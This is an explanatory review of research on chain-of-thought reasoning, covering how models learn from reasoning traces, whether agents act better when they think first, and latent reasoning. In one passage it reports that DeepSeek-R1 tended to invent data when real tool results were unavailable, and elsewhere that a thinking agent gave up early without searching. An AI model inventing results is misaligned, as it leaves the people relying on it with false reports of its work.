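Written steps can help even if nobody has supplied traces. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) gives the example of a question about the climate of France's capital. An encyclopedia's page on France names Paris as the capital, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but few pages connect France directly to its capital's climate. A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" can use two connections it has seen often.

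In symbols, a model that has rarely seen A and C together can go through B:

P(C | A) = Σ_B P(C | B) · P(B | A)

Estimating C from A through B is correct as long as A affects C only through B. Prystawski and colleagues prove that, for a simple chain of variables, estimating through the intermediate variables is less biased than estimating directly when the training data shows only neighbouring pairs. The direct estimate for a distant pair is a uniform guess, while the estimate through the intermediate variables lies between that guess and the true value.

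They then trained small transformers on artificial worlds of 100 variables, each with the value 0 or 1. Each training sample included only some of the variables, and 25 strongly related pairs never appeared together. When the samples consisted of variables that influence each other, the models predicted these pairs much more accurately if they first generated the variables in between. Generating irrelevant variables first didn't help. When the samples included nearly all the variables at once, intermediate steps didn't help substantially.

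The models hardly needed reasoning steps for pairs of variables they had often seen together. But a model that saw nearly all the variables and predicted directly needed over three times as much training to match one that saw only local groups and reasoned through the steps.

This supports Yao's argument that reasoning lets a model apply its knowledge to unfamiliar tasks, because a general agent will often face combinations of facts that never appeared together in its training data. However, the artificial worlds were very simple, and Prystawski and colleagues say their findings apply less to methods that give the model worked examples.

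### Traces that end in wrong answers

In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found that model-written traces with wrong answers are often better training data than correct solutions written by people. This suggests that models don't learn just by absorbing valid steps. They had a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters write 64 solutions to each training problem, and picked one that reached the right answer and one that didn't. They then fine-tuned smaller models on one type of solution at a time. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved at the best point in each training run.

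| Test and model | Human solutions | Model's solutions, wrong answers | Model's solutions, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Gemma 2B | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| MATH, Gemma 9B | 30 | 32 | 34 |
| GSM8K, Gemma 2B | 29 | 40 | 38 |
| GSM8K, Llama 8B | 39 | 59 | 58 |
| Short Python programs, Gemma 2B | 22 | 26 | 29 |
| Short Python programs, Qwen 1.5B | 28 | 45 | 47 |
| Countdown, Gemma 2B | – | 16 | 36 |

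The GSM8K comparison used only 594 examples of each type. Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, has no human-written solutions. Right answers made by far the biggest difference on Countdown, perhaps because a single wrong operation makes the whole solution wrong.

Chandra and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that text from a similar model is closer to what the student would write, and therefore easier to learn from. Gemma 2B's initial loss was 0.86 on the human solutions but only 0.57 to 0.58 on the model-written ones. To test this explanation, they had the larger model paraphrase the human solutions without adding anything. Accuracy on MATH rose from 17% to 20% for Gemma 2B and from 30% to 37% for Gemma 9B, higher than with any other data. However, the paraphrases were only slightly more predictable than the originals, with a perplexity of 3.87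 compared with 4.00, and they may also have been clearer.

The other explanation is that a trace with a wrong answer can contain many correct steps. The researchers read ten Gemma traces with wrong answers and ten with right answers. Six of the wrong-answer traces had only minor problems, while four of the right-answer traces were fundamentally flawed. In one of those four, the model confused the cases when counting the possible programmes of four courses but still reached the correct total of nine.

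To find out how much error a model can tolerate, they asked the larger model for completely flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas. They then trained Gemma 2B on a mix of these and traces with right answers.

| Share of completely flawed traces | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| None | 23% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 75% | 12% |
| 100% | 8% |

Accuracy fell steadily even though the starting loss stayed between 0.55 and 0.59, so the flawed traces were just as close to the student's own style. A model trained only on flawed traces solved 8%, compared with 12% for a model with no fine-tuning. Ordinary traces that also ended in wrong answers had almost the same starting loss, but a model trained on them solved 19%, most likely because they contained better steps.

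### Structure against content

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct long traces from a reasoning model, and then on damaged versions of them. For the version with wrong answers, they used a similar number of other traces.

| Training data | Average on four mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 56.7% |
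| Correct traces | 66.3% |
| Traces with wrong answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| Phrases such as "Wait" removed | 63.0% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, final solution kept | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other traces | 44.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters, while the content of individual steps has little effect. The failures also show that sounding like a reasoning model isn't enough. After training on shuffled steps, the model began over 92% of its responses with a word like "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. When the researchers deleted two-thirds of the steps, the model used such phrases 45 times as often as before fine-tuning and wrote nine times as much, but scored lower on average.

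The result with random digits is weaker evidence against the importance of content than it seems. If 70% of the digits are random, a digit still has its correct value about 37% of the time (30% unchanged plus 7% by chance), while each of the nine wrong values appears only 7% of the time. The correct digit is still the best prediction, and a model can learn it from enough noisy examples. When every digit is random, all ten values are equally likely and the model has nothing to learn from them, which would explain the sudden fall to 2.7%.

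Random errors of this sort tend to cancel out over thousands of examples. But a false lemma is written as a plausible argument, and the student can learn to argue that way. This may be why a 25% share of flawed traces hurt Gemma's performance, while Qwen tolerated 70% random digits.

Structure is also hard to separate from content. In the sum 29 + 57, "carry 1" is useful only if it comes before the tens column is added. Shuffling the steps leaves every sentence intact, but some now use results the trace hasn't reached yet. Li and colleagues showed that the connections between steps matter, and those connections are part of what the steps mean.

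Training the model on traces with all the steps deleted made it do worse than without any fine-tuning, even though what remained was a correct solution with a full explanation. Training on short solutions from a public dataset also lowered its scores on all four tests. DeepSeek argued that human solutions leave out the checking and reconsidering. This may explain the lower scores, since a finished solution doesn't show how to recover from a mistake.

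### Traces from the wrong problem

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) in Kambhampati's group trained small transformers from scratch on 500,000 mazes. They went further with a swapped version of the data, in which each maze kept its correct path but was paired with the record of an A* search on an unrelated maze. The table shows how often models trained on one kind of maze found a valid path.

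| Test mazes | Trained on paths only | Trained on correct traces | Trained on swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Another kind without loops | 6.9% | 83.2% | 85.0% |
| Long corridors with few branches | 0.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Caves with loops | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |

The models trained on swapped traces wrote no valid traces. When the researchers trained and tested another pair of models on mazes with loops, the advantage of swapped traces was much larger. The model trained on swapped traces scored 89.1%, and the other scored 56.2%.

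CoT information can't explain this, because an unrelated trace doesn't help to identify the right procedure. The swapped traces still show how moves work in mazes generally, give the model more forward passes before it writes the path, and provide more text to learn from. Any or all of these could have helped, and the comparison doesn't separate them.

In a smaller experiment with 50,000 mazes, Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the traces. As the share of swapped traces increased, accuracy fell, then rose, and eventually matched or exceeded that of the model trained on correct traces. They conclude that consistency matters more than correctness, possibly because a model can learn to ignore traces that are always irrelevant but has more trouble with traces that are only sometimes reliable.

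Reinforcement learning with outcome rewards didn't make the traces more valid. On mazes with loops, the model trained on correct traces improved from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths that followed a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

These results seem to contradict those of Li and colleagues, whose model got much worse when they inserted steps from other problems. But Li and colleagues mixed steps from several sources within one trace, while each swapped maze trace was internally coherent. The tasks also differ, since a network may be able to solve a maze without using the intermediate results in the trace, whereas solving a contest problem in mathematics may depend on them. Valmeekam and colleagues got largely similar results when they fine-tuned a pretrained model with eight billion parameters on the mazes, so the disagreement isn't simply due to training from scratch.

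### Traces that are hard to read

Even when traces are relevant, the ones that teach a model best may be unpleasant to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) fine-tuned four models to answer questions about which events happened at the same time, using DeepSeek-R1's traces, summaries of them, explanations written afterwards, and short correct traces that a program generated from the relevant facts. R1's traces gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models.

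They then showed each type to 25 people, who rated five examples from 1 to 5. R1's traces came last on every measure of interpretability. They scored 3.46 on whether readers could follow each step, compared with 4.84 for the generated traces, which had been among the worst for training. Readers also found R1's traces far more mentally demanding.

Bhambri and colleagues' experiment shows that being easy to read and being good training data are different qualities. R1's traces are long and repetitive, which tires a reader but gives a model more working to imitate and more tokens to compute with. The researchers go further and infer that useful traces need not have semantic structure, but their experiment doesn't show this. They kept only the traces that led to correct answers, so these were hardly meaningless.

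A model evidently learns whatever patterns recur across thousands of traces, rather than checking each step and keeping the valid ones. Good steps are valuable when they form such a pattern, and errors do more damage when they recur than when they are scattered. The maze results show that some benefits of traces don't depend on their meaning, but the steady decline in performance on MATH with flawed traces is strong evidence that meaning matters when the answer depends on the intermediate steps.

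### Adding ability or drawing it out

If a few thousand imperfect traces can improve a model so much, perhaps it could already reason and the traces only drew this out. Researchers have tested the same idea for reinforcement learning by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

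Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first 90% of the time and the second never. The average success rate on one attempt rises from 2% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each, the base model would have a 99.4% chance of solving each problem, while the trained model would solve only the first.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models on one attempt at problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version in 128 attempts. They conclude that reinforcement learning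 made existing lines of reasoning more likely and often narrowed the range of problems a model could solve.

With so many attempts, a model might get some answers right by guessing, so the researchers read the chains of thought for the hardest questions that the base model got right at least once. On GSM8K, 24 of 25 such questions had at least one valid chain. Programs are hard to guess because they have to pass a set of tests.

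This result is unsurprising, because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails. But as the model gets better at easy problems, it may start to solve harder ones occasionally, and training can then reinforce those successes. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with a curriculum can take a model's reasoning beyond that of the base model.

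It is also debatable what should count as an ability. An agent rebooking a cancelled flight can't make 256 bookings to get one right. Unless something can check the attempts before they take effect, a base model's rare successes are useless to an agent, and a rise in success rate from 2% to 90% is in practice a new ability.

Yue and colleagues think distillation is different because a student can learn new patterns of reasoning from its teacher. They report that distilled models often solve a wider range of problems than their base models. The evidence from Li and colleagues points more towards traces drawing out abilities the model already has. After fine-tuning on 17,000 traces, one answer from their model was about as good as the best of 2 to 16 answers from the original. Student models that rarely succeeded even with eight attempts gained little from the traces. Updating fewer than 5%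 of the parameters also worked about as well as updating all of them, which suggests that the model didn't need to store much new knowledge. Both findings can be right, since a small set of traces may mainly make a model more reliable while a much larger set teaches it new methods.

In *Hint Tuning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an ordinary model the beginning of a reasoning model's trace on contest problems. With a short extract, it solved 23–33% of the problems it had failed on its own. The useful parts mostly came early in the trace, and adding more sometimes turned a success back into a failure. Fan and colleagues see this as evidence of latent ability. That is only partly convincing, because an extract may contain a key idea that the model couldn't have found itself.

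What a model can do with its training when the rules change matters more for a general agent than how many attempts it needs. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained a model on a card game in which it must combine four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a second task, the model followed directions through a city using compass points, and the test required "left" and "right" instead. For the text versions of the tasks, the results under the new rules were:

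| Task under the new rules | At the start | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, games won | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Navigation, correct steps | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |

The fall to 1.3% suggests that fine-tuning on compass points had left the model unable to follow the new instruction. Reinforcement learning avoided this, although its gain in the card game was small. It also needed some supervised fine-tuning first, because without it the model didn't keep to the required output format.

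Chu and colleagues trained on a single version of the rules for each task, so the examples gave little evidence that the rules could change. The fine-tuned model's weaker generalization may therefore be due more to the choice of examples than to imitation. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) explores this explanation in models that handle both images and text, and proposes filtering the fine-tuning data to close the gap with reinforcement learning. It also notes that fine-tuning fairly small models on a stronger model's output can produce better reasoning than reinforcement learning, as it did when DeepSeek trained a Qwen model on R1's traces.

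## Whether agents act better when they reason first

Training on reasoning traces makes models better at hard questions, but an agent can look up some of what a model answering a question would have to work out. Researchers test whether reasoning helps an agent act by running the same agent with and without written thoughts. In 2022, the agents with thoughts clearly did better. Newer results are mixed and depend a good deal on whether a study compares some reasoning with none, or more reasoning with less.

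### The first comparisons

ReAct gave the 540-billion-parameter PaLM a few example episodes in which a person had written thoughts between the actions. The comparison used the same episodes with only the thoughts removed. Neither version changed the model's parameters.

One test was ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation in which the agent might have to find a knife, clean it and put it on a counter. Another was WebShop, a simulated online shop with more than a million real products, where the agent has to buy one that fits a customer's description. The third was HotpotQA, in which the agent answers questions by searching Wikipedia.

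| Task | Actions only | Thoughts and actions |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, best of six prompts | 45% | 71% |
| WebShop | 30.1% | 40.0% |
| HotpotQA | 25.7% | 27.4% |

In ALFWorld, even the worst of the six prompts with thoughts succeeded more often (48%) than the best prompt without them. Agents without thoughts often failed to break the task into parts or lost track of what they had already done. In WebShop, the agent with thoughts also beat agents trained on the shop with imitation and reinforcement learning, but human experts did better, succeeding about 60% of the time.

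The content of the thoughts mattered too. In another version of the ALFWorld experiment, the thoughts covered only the state of the house and the next thing to do. Success fell to 53%, so about two-thirds of the gain over the agent without thoughts depended on richer ones, such as a guess about where people usually keep a knife. This fits Yao's argument that thoughts let an agent use what it has learned from text. But the thoughts in the prompt's examples also explain why the person took each action, so the agent without thoughts had a less informative prompt as well as less room to reason.

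### Training on whole episodes

Smaller versions of PaLM, with 8 and 62 billion parameters, could not learn this pattern from a few examples. They did worse on HotpotQA when prompted to think and act than when prompted to answer directly, write a chain of thought without searching, or search without writing thoughts.

After the ReAct researchers fine-tuned the smaller models on 3,000 episodes that had ended in a correct answer, combining thinking and acting became the best of the four methods. With this training, the 8-billion-parameter model beat every prompted version of the 62-billion-parameter model, and the 62-billion-parameter model beat every prompted version of the largest one. Models trained to search, with or without thoughts, did much better than models trained to answer from memory.

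Training on agent traces usually means minimising

L(θ) = −Σₜ [ log p_θ(zₜ | hₜ) + log p_θ(aₜ | hₜ, zₜ) ]

where hₜ is the history before step t, zₜ is the thought and aₜ is the action. As in Gato's training, the loss leaves out the observations. Removing the first term and every zₜ gives the plain imitation of actions that Gato used.

Later work showed that fine-tuning an agent takes few episodes. In *FireAct* (2023), Chen, Shu and colleagues fine-tuned models on 500 episodes written by GPT-4. This raised the HotpotQA score of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from 14.8% to 26.2%, and that of GPT-3.5 from 31.4% to 39.2%. *AgentTuning* (2023) used 1,866 episodes from six kinds of task, with a thought before each action, and mixed them with ordinary conversations. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained this way did about as well as GPT-3.5 on agent tasks it had not trained on.

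These gains are relative to the same models before training, so they reflect the combined effect of training on thoughts and actions. Of the three projects, only ReAct compares training with thoughts to training without them.

### A tool that does nothing

In 2025, Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a "think" tool. Calling it only adds a note to the history, so it is a ReAct thought written as a tool call. The model can use it in the middle of a task, such as after a search result arrives. Anthropic tested it on τ-bench, the customer service test with the airline rules that the Denver traveller's agent has to follow.

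On the airline tasks, the average success rate rose from 37% to 57% when the tool was combined with an improved prompt. The prompt gave examples of how to think about the airline's rules, including one that calculated bag fees for three passengers. Without those examples, the tool helped much less, about as much as the model's built-in extended thinking. On the easier retail tasks, the tool raised success from 78.3% to 81.2% with no special prompt, while extended thinking lowered it slightly. On repairs to real software, the effect of the tool alone averaged 1.6%.

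The large airline gain can't be attributed to reasoning alone, because the baseline had no worked example of a bag calculation. The gain does suggest that an agent has to know what to think about. In the case of the traveller in Denver, a note on the free bag in an economy fare helps more than a page of general reflection.

### Switching thinking on and off

Some open models can run with thinking on or off, so researchers can compare the two without changing the parameters. *Can Small Agent Collaboration Beat a Single Big LLM?* (Żywot, Chen and de Rijke, 2026) reports this comparison for Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters on GAIA, a set of questions that require searching the web, doing calculations and using attached files. One model played several roles, including planner, searcher and programmer. The table shows the results from the first version of the study, converted to correct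 answers out of 165.

| Model | No thinking | Only the planner thinks | Every role thinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 22 | 18 | 15 |
| 4B, tuned to follow instructions | 27 | 30 | 26 |
| 8B | 17 | 21 | 27 |
| 14B | 29 | 32 | 34 |
| 32B | 42 | 34 | 38 |
| All five together | 137 | 135 | 140 |

The totals are nearly the same. Żywot and colleagues suggest that the 32B model did best without thinking because it could already coordinate its tools, but a difference of four correct answers could easily be due to chance. The evidence of harm is stronger for the 4B model. When every role used thinking, it correctly answered 3 of the 86 medium-difficulty questions, down from 14, although it got three more of the easiest questions right.

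Without tools, thinking raised the combined score from 64 to 79. Tools made a larger difference than thinking did. With tools but no thinking, the models got 137 right.

The gain from thinking was much clearer in a revised system, where an "orchestrator" chose the tools and gave short assignments to sub-agents. The orchestrator and sub-agents all ran on the 8B model. Enabling thinking only for the orchestrator raised the number of correct answers on GAIA from 21 (12.7%) to 38 (23.0%), an increase too large to attribute to chance.

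The individual cases show how thinking helped. One question was what a character says in an online video. Without thinking, the orchestrator called a nonexistent video tool 15 times and ran out of turns. With thinking, it worked out that it had no such tool and found the line with one web search. Another question was which shop in a table had the lowest ratio of revenue to rent. Both versions read the file, but only the one that had planned the calculation beforehand did anything useful with the data.

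Better planning also cut turns and tool calls by about half, so thinking by the orchestrator added only 0.6 seconds to the average question. Thinking by the sub-agents added 6.1 seconds because they wrote a trace for every assignment and the orchestrator gave them about as many assignments as before. This suggests that thinking is more useful when an agent decides what to do next than when it carries out a narrow instruction.

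The system also kept its opening plan and a short record of each step. When the researchers removed this memory, accuracy fell from 55.0% to 36.7% on AIME mathematics problems, hardly changed on GAIA, and rose from 14% to 18% on a test that requires combining facts from several documents. An old plan evidently helps with a long calculation but can hinder the system when searches keep finding new facts.

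### Thinking instead of looking

Żywot and colleagues found three ways that thinking made an agent worse. In each, the agent relied on its own reasoning when it should have used a tool.

An agent that reasons first may skip a tool it needs. One task was to find the smallest number of phone towers that would cover five houses along a road. Without thinking, the 32B model wrote a short program and got the right answer, 3. With thinking, it tried to do the calculation itself and answered 0.

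Thinking can also introduce errors into a search. When asked about the actor who played Ray in the Polish version of *Everybody Loves Raymond*, the 4B model without thinking looked up the actor, then his role in another series, and answered correctly after two searches. The thinking version generated the name Richard Lewis for the actor, used it in later searches, and answered incorrectly after seven.

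In the third pattern, the agent gives up early. An 8B orchestrator reasoned that it couldn't reach an older version of an online document, so it returned an apology without searching. The non-thinking version of the orchestrator tried to find the document.

Probability theory explains why thought can't replace a missing observation. Suppose F is a fact about the world, such as today's fare to Boston, and h is everything the agent has seen. It produces its thought z from h and its parameters θ, perhaps with some random choices that have nothing to do with the fare. Then

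I(F; z | h, θ) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The thought may help the agent use what it already knows, but it can't add information about the fare. A search can. When the agent has all the prices and still has to add the bag fees, the position is reversed, because another search would tell it nothing new.

Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) found similar behaviour in software agents. In *The Danger of Overthinking*, they examined 4,018 attempts to repair real programs and had a language model rate each one for overthinking, meaning a preference for internal simulation over feedback from the environment. Some agents kept planning without acting. Others issued several actions at once without waiting for results, or stopped because of an outcome they had predicted but not checked. Attempts with higher overthinking scores succeeded less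 often.

A hard bug can cause both failure and long, confused deliberation, so this doesn't mean that the agents would have done better with less reasoning. In the same study, OpenAI's o1 repaired 29.1% of the programs at high effort and 21.0% at low effort. Choosing whichever of two low-effort attempts showed less overthinking raised the result to 27.3% and cost $800, compared with $1,400 for high effort. Overthinking here refers more to ignoring the environment than to writing too many words.

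In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) compared spending tokens on longer thoughts with spending them on more steps. They told a web agent built on Gemma 3 12B to check its work again when it was about to finish, which gave it more steps on the website. Its success rate rose from about 23% to more than 28%. For the same total number of tokens, extra steps helped more than longer thoughts. They then trained agents by reinforcement learning, gradually increasing the number of steps allowed. Their agents still wrote a thought before each action, so the result favours short thoughts and more steps but doesn't show that agents can do without thoughts.

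### Some reasoning and more reasoning

Most published results compare an agent's success rate only between low and maximum reasoning effort, which measures the benefit of more reasoning. Measuring the benefit of some reasoning over none requires comparing low effort with no reasoning, and the two benefits can be very different.

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra at different levels of reasoning effort on two setups. On the standard setup, Astra scored 17.7 points lower with low effort than with no reasoning, and 45.2 points higher with maximum effort than with low. On the setup adapted to OpenAI's models, some reasoning added 1.3 points and more reasoning added another 0.6. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning on the adapted setup than with maximum effort on the standard one.

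Other results for recent models start at low effort:

| Model and test | Low | Medium | High | Extra high | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 43 | 52 | 55 | 55 | 57 |
| Claude Fable 5, FrontierCode Diamond | 11.5% | – | – | 29.3% | 30.9% |

The Artificial Analysis index combines knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge, so only part of it tests agents. Nine of the 14 points gained between low and maximum effort come from the first step up from low. Anthropic's system card, as reported by Digital Applied (2026), gives scores for FrontierCode Diamond, a set of hard, realistic programming tasks. Higher effort nearly tripled Fable 5's score, but GPT-5.5 stayed near 5–6% at every setting. The tasks may have been too hard for GPT-5.5, since longer reasoning can't help much if the model rarely finds a workable approach.

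Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* describes the same levelling off in a newer model. Going from medium to high effort raised scores on most of the coding and knowledge-work tests Anthropic tracks, but gains above high were uneven. On internal coding tests, extra-high effort raised scores slightly and used many more tokens. Anthropic (2026) reports in the system card for the earlier Fable 5 that the model did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, at high effort rather than maximum. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* also notes that performance typically levels off as thinking time increases.

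A better model can also make up for less reasoning. According to claudefa.st, a blog about Claude, Fable 5.1 at low effort beat Fable 5 at maximum on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work. Anthropic says the next version at low effort scored close to Fable 5.1 at higher settings. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company recommends the smaller Opus 5.5 at medium effort for most tasks. That advice takes cost into account as well as quality.

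More reasoning can make an agent cheaper to run. In ARC Prize's tests of Astra on ARC-AGI-3, the run at maximum reasoning effort was the cheapest on both setups. On the standard setup, it cost $26,098, while the run with no reasoning cost the most, at $49,791. This is probably because an agent that chooses well needs fewer turns, and the model has to process the history again on each turn.

A strict length limit can make long reasoning look worse than it is. *Don't Overthink, Don't Underthink* (Mia and Amini, 2026) compared three small models on GAIA, cutting every response off at 4,096 tokens. Phi-4-reasoning wrote the most and answered 11.5% of the questions correctly, against 12.1% for Qwen3.5-4B and 5.5% for Llama-3.1-8B. But Phi-4-reasoning reached the limit on 164 of 165 questions and left 130 answers incomplete. Of the 35 it completed, 19 were right, compared with 20 of 99 for Qwen.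 Phi-4-reasoning may have completed mainly the easier questions, so this doesn't prove that it was the better model, but its overall score mostly reflects the cutoff.

The experiment also provides little evidence about choosing actions, because Qwen3.5-4B picked the tools in all three cases and the other models only wrote the final answer. Mia and Amini had GPT-4.1 label each attempt, and every attempt it labeled "under-reasoning" had ended in a wrong or incomplete answer. This result follows partly from the label's definition, which included stopping too soon.

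### Reasoning about what to do next

Extra reasoning seems to help most when the agent uses it to manage a long task. In *Thinking Before Thinking*, Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) built an agent whose controller assigns work to "workers". In each cycle, the controller reviews the workers' findings, proposes next steps, judges which is worth the resources it would use, and assigns it. A simpler agent had the same workers but chose each action in a single model call.

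Both agents had the same budget of model calls. If the controller uses cₜ calls in cycle t and the workers use wₜ, the remaining budget is

bₜ₊₁ = bₜ − cₜ − wₜ

An agent limited to 100 calls has 60 left for work if it spends 40 on deliberation, and 90 if it spends 10. The extra deliberation is worthwhile only if it improves each piece of work enough to make up for the 30 fewer work calls.

An agent that deliberated before acting scored higher than a simpler agent in all 12 comparisons, which covered three models on four tests. The budget was 100 calls on the three reasoning tests and 1,200 on the fourth, which involved rebuilding computer programs. The average gain on each test was between 3.6 and 4.2 points. The largest difference that Dahal and colleagues highlight was for GPT-5.5 on program rebuilding, where the deliberating agent scored 71.5% and the simpler agent 63.7%. The deliberating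 agent's lead grew with the budget, but with a small budget the overhead could make it perform worse than the simpler agent.

However, even the simpler agent ran on a reasoning model, so these results concern adding reasoning to an agent that already reasons. The deliberating agent also kept a shorter summary of its progress and used its memory differently. Dahal and colleagues say their comparison doesn't separate the effects of these differences.

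*Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) found a similar advantage when an agent decides how to divide each task as it arrives. Its agent beat the best competing design by 24.8% on average across four tests. The competing agents tended to assign too much work to a single model call, which then stopped early or made things up. In this case, more deliberate planning reduced one of the failures that Żywot and colleagues attributed to thinking.

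### What switching reasoning off measures

The effort comparisons above all change a setting on an already trained model. That model may have learned to rely on the reasoning that a lower setting removes, which can make reasoning look more valuable than it is.

Let S(R, R) be the success rate of an agent that trains with reasoning and uses it, S(R, N) the rate of the same agent with reasoning switched off, and S(N, N) the rate of an agent that trained to act without it. Then

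S(R, R) − S(R, N) = [S(R, R) − S(N, N)] + [S(N, N) − S(R, N)]

The left side is what the usual test measures. The first bracket is the quantity in dispute, which is how much better an agent that reasons performs than one trained to act without reasoning. The second bracket is how much the difference in training affects performance when both agents act without reasoning.

The drop in an agent's performance when its reasoning is removed doesn't show how much reasoning helps, because that depends on how well an agent trained to act directly would do. Suppose an agent completes 70% of its tasks with reasoning and 50% without, a drop of 20 points. If an agent trained to act directly would complete 65%, reasoning adds only 5 points, and the other 15 come from taking it away from a model that depended on it. If the direct agent would complete only 40%, reasoning adds 30 points, and training with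 reasoning has also taught the first agent something it keeps when the reasoning stops.

Anthropic says that the effort setting affects how many tool calls Fable 5.2 makes as well as how much it reasons, and that the model is more likely to stop before finishing a long task at low or medium effort. Anthropic suggests adding an instruction to persist. Some of the benefit of high effort on agent tasks may therefore come from persistence, which a developer could encourage without increasing the amount of reasoning.

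The available reasoning settings limit what outsiders can test. OpenAI's public effort settings for GPT-6 Astra start at "low", although ARC Prize tested it at "none". The smaller GPT-6.1 Terra does have a "none" setting, according to OpenAI's model guide. Telling Fable 5.2 to answer directly didn't stop it from thinking at medium effort or above. The main benchmark scores in OpenAI's Astra announcement are the best achieved at any effort level, so they don't show how much reasoning contributed.

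Comparing a reasoning model with a different, ordinary model doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models also differ in size, data and training. Zhou, Tie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios*, tested three ordinary and five reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 produced correct plans 94% of the time and GPT-4o only 20%, but R1 called tools with the right parameters only 16% of the time, against 89% for GPT-4o. R1 tended to invent data when real results weren't available. Long reasoning doesn't necessarily cause this failure, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 86% on the same tool test with its thinking on. Zhou and colleagues also ran every model in the ReAct format, which prompts even ordinary models to write thoughts, so the study compares brief reasoning with long reasoning more than reasoning with none.

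The fair test is to train two copies of one pretrained model in the same way, but let only one write thoughts before acting. Writing thoughts takes extra computation, so researchers would have to compare the copies after equal numbers of attempts and again after equal amounts of computation. They would also have to keep the other copy, the direct agent, from writing out its reasoning in notes, search queries or code comments. They would test both copies in unfamiliar environments, because a direct agent might do well on familiar tasks and still fail as a general agent.

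Training a third copy to imitate the reasoning agent's successful actions, with all the thoughts deleted, would make the result more informative. If this copy did as well as the reasoning agent, written reasoning would be necessary at most for finding good actions in training. Some robots already train with reasoning and run without it.

The ReAct fine-tuning experiment was a small version of this test. The researchers trained the same PaLM models on episodes with thoughts and on episodes without them, then ran each model the way it had been trained. The models with thoughts did better. This design avoids the main fault of switching reasoning off. But the models only imitated 3,000 episodes of one kind of task, so they had little chance to learn their own ways of acting without thoughts, and the test on HotpotQA didn't put them in a new kind of environment.

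Even in the full experiment, both copies would have learned from pre-training text in which people explain their reasons at length. In recent years, such text has also included explanations written by models. If the direct copy did well, that would show that an agent can learn to act without writing its own reasoning, but its ability might still come from the reasoning in its pre-training data.

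## Whether hidden computation can replace written steps

An agent that doesn't write its reasoning may still reason inside the network. This latent reasoning is extra computation that stays in the model's activations. Only some methods for moving reasoning out of text give the network more steps in sequence, as a written chain does. The others train it to use its existing layers better or let it do more work in parallel.

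### Deleting the steps during training

In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) start with a model that has learned to write out its steps, and then delete those steps a few tokens at a time. This is a form of internalisation, which means training a model to keep the benefit of written steps after the steps are gone. When the first s tokens of each trace have been deleted, the model trains on what remains:

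L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(rₜ | x, rₛ₊₁…rₜ₋₁) − Σⱼ log p_θ(yⱼ | x, rₛ₊₁…rₘ, y₁…yⱼ₋₁)

The first sum in the loss covers only the tokens after position s. For 29 + 57, the full trace contains the ones column, then the tens column, then the answer, 86. Once training removes the ones column, the model must compute the carry internally before it can write the tens column. The model trains on this step before the tens column is removed too. By the end, only the answer is left, and the loss is the same as in ordinary answer-only training.

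With this method, GPT-2 Small learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy. Ordinary training on answers failed beyond four digits. Both versions have the same 12 layers and write only the answer, so the ordinary version had enough depth but failed to learn. This is good evidence that a model can need written steps during training without needing them in use.

Multiplication suits the method because a network can do much of it in parallel. On GSM8K word problems, Mistral 7B trained with the method scored 51% without writing any steps, compared with 38% after answer-only training and 68% with written steps. The method therefore gave 13 of the 30 percentage points that written steps added over answer-only training.

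### Feeding the last layer back to the first

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) removed the words but kept the extra forward passes. Their method, Coconut, appears in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. Coconut skips the token between one pass and the next, and feeds the last layer's vector straight back in:

eₜ₊₁ = hₜ

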